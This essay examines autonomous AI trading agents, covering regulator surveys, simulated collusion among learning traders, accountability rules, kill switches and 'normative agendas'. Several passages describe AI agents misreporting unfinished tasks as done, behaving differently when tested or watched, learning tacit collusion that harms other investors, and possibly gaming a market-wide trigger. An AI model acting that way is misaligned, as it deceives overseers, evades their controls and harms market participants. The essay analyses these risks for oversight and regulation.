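The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, published a survey of AI use in October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the share of firms using agents with each degree of autonomy. A firm could report more than one degree.

| What the agents may do | Firms |
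|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover financial work of all kinds. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that autonomous trading remains limited. Fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they described their own practices.

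Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. For example, an agent might read company reports overnight and leave an analyst to decide what to do about them.

Research and trading are not entirely separate, however. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024) wrote that, as he understood it, firms were using deep learning to find trading signals and then building those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. In the arrangement he describes, AI influences many trades, but a conventional program places the orders without a person approving each one.

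Lopez Lira's slides, *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, mention that some investors use strategies based on language models to manage $50 million. They also note that such trading has no clear rules or objective function, the formula that a conventional program maximises. In one example, a model receives the news that the insurer Cigna has given up its pursuit of its rival Humana. The model's answer is that Humana's shares could fall because investors no longer expect a takeover premium. This is a sensible reason to sell, and a manager could assess it, but she would not know whether it had produced the model's answer.

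### Traders that learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied a different kind of trader that starts with no knowledge of markets and learns by trial and error. In their simulated market, several AI speculators have private information about an asset's value. Other traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, which adds noise to the price. The speculators cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

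Speculators who know that an asset is too cheap can profit by buying it, but their orders push the price up and use up the opportunity. They would earn most as a group if they all bought gently. Each of them, though, is tempted to buy hard while the others hold back. With invented figures for two speculators, one speculator's profit in a single round might be:

| | Rival trades gently | Rival trades hard |
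|---|---|---|
| Trade gently | 10 | 4 |
| Trade hard | 13 | 6 |

In a single round, trading hard pays better whatever the rival does, so both end up with 6. Over many rounds, a speculator can learn a price-trigger strategy. It trades gently until the price moves more than gentle trading would explain, then trades hard in response. Suppose it never returns to gentle trading. A rival that breaks ranks gains 3 once and loses 4 in every later round. If each round's profit counts δ times as much as the previous round's, breaking ranks pays only when

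3 > 4δ / (1 − δ)

which means when δ is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Any speculator that gives more weight than this to the next round does better by holding back.

A price-trigger strategy requires a fairly quiet market, because otherwise a speculator can't distinguish a rival's large order from noise. In noisy markets the simulated traders reached high profits by another route, which was to learn to be too cautious. A learning trader of this type keeps an estimate of what each action earns and adjusts it after every attempt. In simplified form, leaving out the value of later rounds, the rule is

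new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

where α sets how fast it learns. Say that α is 0.1, and that the trader correctly estimates 13 for trading hard and 10 for trading gently. Then bad luck turns one large order into a loss of 50. The estimate for trading hard drops to 6.7, so the trader switches to gentle orders and seldom finds out that 6.7 is too low. The same bad luck might cost a gentle order only 17. That would lower its estimate to 7.3, still the better of the two, and the trader would keep using it and correct the error. If every trader learns this way, they all hold back, although none of them is responding to the others.

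Hall reports that in some environments the speculators' profits nearly equaled those of a full cartel. Prices also carried less information about the asset's value, and the market became less liquid, which makes large trades more expensive for others. A pension fund trading against the speculators would have borne these costs without seeing anything unusual.

### From simulated markets to real ones

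The simulations are weak evidence of how common such collusion will be. A simulated market can stay the same for as long as the traders need to learn, but real markets change, and a newcomer that traded aggressively would take much of the profit the colluding traders were leaving. Hall also cites a survey by the Dutch regulator, which found that firms trading with their own money mostly used simple statistical models of recent prices and orders, though most saw promise in learning by trial and error.

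Herding starts more easily. Agents can sell at the same moment because they react alike to the same news, without learning from one another. This is more likely when firms buy their AI from the same few suppliers. In the October survey, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网.

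*Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated market that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is building with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will act as portfolio managers, and the researchers will compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the models interpret information, divide up their capital and respond to constraints over time, and what conditions make their decisions more or less alike.

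A one-page outline from the BIS, also titled *Project Logos*, lists a proof of concept and a report as the planned output. The project is meant to examine conditions including stress and uncertainty, as well as ways of intervening in the agents' behaviour. It had produced no public findings by June 2026, when the BIS last updated its description, and was still under way in November.

The comparison with rule-based managers is a good design because it can separate behaviour peculiar to language models from what any investors would do in the same market. But Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. If a model can recognise a simulated market, its calm behaviour there offers only limited reassurance. Herding in the simulation would be more informative, because researchers could vary the models, the prompts and the news to find the cause.

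### Who answers for an algorithm's trade

EU rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, are meant to ensure that someone can answer for each order, but they do not require a person to approve it. When a firm reports a trade to its regulator, it must identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. The firm must give each algorithm a code and use it consistently. It must also be able to tell which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

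The firm needs enough staff who understand its algorithms, and even its compliance staff must understand them in general terms. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must have a kill switch. Five seconds is fast for a person, but a program that sends an order every millisecond could send 5,000 in that time. Automatic limits therefore have to prevent most of the harm.

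Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and it also makes individual managers accountable. Under its senior managers regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can penalise her if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify every year that the staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit to do so. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that it would use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

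All this lets a regulator trace a trade to an algorithm and the algorithm to a manager. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition also requires that the manager be able to understand what the system can do. For a learned model, a general understanding might mean knowing how the firm trained it and where it failed in tests.

Hall asks for more, arguing that a manager must understand a trading model better than a simplified explanation allows, because the same explanation can fit several subtly different models. If a firm chooses a complex model over a simple one and the difference causes harm, the manager is responsible for that difference. This is a good answer to Matthias, who thought nobody had enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for it. The manager did not control what the model learned, but she chose a model she could not fully predict when a more predictable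 one was available. The answer is less fair to a manager whose directors insisted on the complex model, since she could become the moral crumple zone for their decision.

Only 24% of firms in the October survey said they deeply understood the AI systems they bought from others, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. The people who best understand a model may work for a company that the financial regulator does not supervise.

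The FCA took a step towards closing this gap in November 2026 with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). It is less clear that this would apply to a company that only sells a model to a trading firm.

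Most other changes in 2025 and 2026 were guidance. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, drew up twelve practices for adopting AI responsibly, including practices on management oversight, testing and incident handling. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, found that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm to the whole system, but it advised against rushing to write rules.

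Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, as Insurance Journal reported in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Both sides have a point, since simulations do not restrain anyone and a detailed rule for AI agents would be largely guesswork while so few of them trade.

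### Can a person approve every action?

In her June speech, Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions "is unlikely to be realistic". She was talking about shopping and payments as well as trading, but the difficulty is clearest in trading. The London Stock Exchange is open for eight and a half hours a day, so one person approving 10,000 orders a day would have about three seconds for each, with no breaks.

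Approval at that pace would resemble Horowitz and Scharre's example of someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Even with more time, the person might have little basis for a decision. Hall worries that a tiny change in prices could flip a neural network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". Anyone would find it very hard to know whether the model had made an error or had found something important in the pattern of prices. Herbert, the personnel manager, was in the same position when his program left out April.

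There is still a serious case for keeping human approval, and several large trading firms act on it by not letting AI decide trades. One argument is that tests before release may not reveal how an agent will behave afterwards. Breeden herself has compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, according to now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. If AI models do behave this way, a person who reviews a trade before it happens provides a check that does not depend on the tests.

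Hall suspects that markets are resilient partly because human traders are limited. They know different things and make different mistakes, so they rarely all sell at once. A market of near-perfect traders with the same model would lose that protection. Having people approve an AI model's recommendations would not restore it unless they disagreed with the model fairly often, and by Douer and Meyer's measure, people who use a good machine rationally contribute little of their own.

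According to now財經, Breeden also believes that regulators need a human who is responsible for the model, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. She doubts that people can approve every action, but that leaves open whether they should approve some. Human approval is realistic for decisions that are large and can wait. For example, if an agent proposes to move a tenth of a pension fund from shares to bonds, the trustees can take a day to consider it and ask for reasons. Once they agree, a program may split the sale into thousands of orders that nobody needs to see. A firm that relies on human approval would also have to limit the total an agent can trade without it, since many small sales can add up to a large one.

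### The Bank of England's warnings

In 2024 Hall described two imaginary trading agents. The first, Val, estimates what assets are really worth and trades when the price is wrong. Val is so good at this that money moves to agents like it and human traders leave. Prices become more accurate but also more fragile, because the agents have similar models and may fail together when conditions change. Hall had seen something similar as a young trader in the 1990s, when banks and funds copied the methods of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, until the fund nearly collapsed in 1998.

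The second agent, Flo, predicts what other traders will do. If it earns most when markets are unstable, it might learn to make a shock worse. This tendency could stay hidden on ordinary days. Hall suggested training such agents on the regulator's rule book, then testing whether they valued compliance itself or only avoided getting caught. He also wanted firms to set internal loss limits and keep human oversight, including a kill switch.

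Hall stressed that he was describing possible future systems, not anything he saw in the market. In October 2025 he told the Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The dangers are much the same as in 2024, but AI agents have become far more capable since then.

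Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. The Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, according to Business Quarter, but it wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It warned that even if every agent did what its owner intended, agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. It also found no settled answer to who should compensate people when an agent's transaction goes wrong. To decide, a firm would have to establish which agent began the transaction, on whose behalf and with what authority.

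### A switch for the whole market

A firm's kill switch is little help if every agent is working as intended. Breeden therefore suggested research into market-wide safeguards that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also suggested studying whether agents' objectives could include public goals such as stability.

Stock markets already pause trading when prices fall far enough, and the pause works the same way whether people or AI models are selling. A switch that shut off only AI agents would be more selective, but it could remove buyers as well as sellers, as firms' automatic shutdowns did during the flash crash. It would also be hard to determine which agents to shut off. Orders on European exchanges carry a code that shows which algorithm, if any, sent them. But each code identifies one firm's program, and the cause of the trouble might be a language model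 that twenty firms' programs depend on. Regulators would need a register of those dependencies before the crisis began.

Someone would also have to decide when to use the switch. An automatic trigger is fast, but agents might learn the trigger price and sell just before the market reaches it. An official could take more into account but might hesitate for the same reasons as a trading firm's staff, and a mistake would affect far more people.

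No switch of this sort would catch the collusion in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations, because the collusion does not cause a collapse and the market might look orderly to anyone watching prices.

### Settling in advance what an agent may do

If people cannot approve each action, they can try to settle beforehand which actions are acceptable. This is what Baum and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper, the one about the agent that turned students away. They call the document that the person in charge writes a normative agenda, and it has four kinds of content. The firm that sold the bakery shares might write one like this:

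| Part of the agenda | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Earn a steady return for clients over several years |
| Boundaries | Trade only large British companies, and never place an order with the intention of cancelling it |
| Considerations | Avoid heavy selling when few buyers remain |
| Triggers for calling a person | The day's losses pass £500,000, or sales of one share pass a tenth of its usual daily volume |

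The agent then trades without asking unless it reaches a trigger, and a manager later reviews both its trades and the agenda.

Trading firms already do part of this with position limits and automatic stops. The proposal adds the considerations, which firms cannot express as a fixed cap, and a duty to look for patterns across many trades. It would work well if an agent began buying shares nobody wanted, since the trigger would stop the agent and a person could take over. Baum and colleagues also cite live tests in which AI agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A trading firm can guard against this better than most users of agents because it can check an agent's reports against the exchange's records.

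Under the senior managers regime, a manager who took every reasonable step may escape a penalty, and then perhaps nobody has to explain what happened. Baum and colleagues argue that she still owes an explanation to the people harmed, even if she deserves no blame, because she had the opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. They call this strict moral answerability. If the agent's software failed to follow a sound agenda, its supplier also owes an explanation, but that does not reduce the manager's duty.

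This would only partly answer the client who asked about the bakeries. The manager could explain why she let the agent sell shares based on a score and how she had checked its earlier sales, but she still could not say what was wrong with the bakeries. If her clients are entitled to that explanation, her agenda would have to forbid sales for which the firm can find no reason, and the firm would give up any profit from them.

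Baum and colleagues admit that the documents can become a ritual that creates only an illusion of control. The annual certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed shows how easily this happens. Baum and colleagues think a firm should delay using a high-risk agent if it cannot make the agent follow an agenda and cannot inspect the results. This standard is demanding for a trading firm because its competitors may use such agents while it waits.

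Learned collusion is a harder test. Two firms could each write an agenda that forbids contact with competitors, and their agents could obey it completely while learning to trade less aggressively. Each manager would see modest orders and good profits, and would have no reason to revise the agenda. A student in the research group who could not get a meeting might complain, but investors harmed by collusion get slightly worse prices and never find out. Baum and colleagues exclude such cases. Their account covers one person supervising agents, not agents that act jointly or institutions in charge of agents, such as trading firms, whose agents deal with other firms' agents all day.

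Regulators would therefore have to help. They could write some of the agenda themselves, as Hall's rule book and Breeden's public goals suggest. But a rule against holding back would be hard to write, because honest traders also keep their orders small to avoid moving the price. The difference is how an agent would respond if its rivals behaved differently, which is a question about tracking. A regulator could test this by placing a firm's agent in a simulated market with a rival that suddenly trades aggressively, and checking whether the agent retaliates and later returns to gentle trading. An agent that had merely learned too much caution would pass this test, but its firm has a motive to correct it, because bolder orders would earn more.
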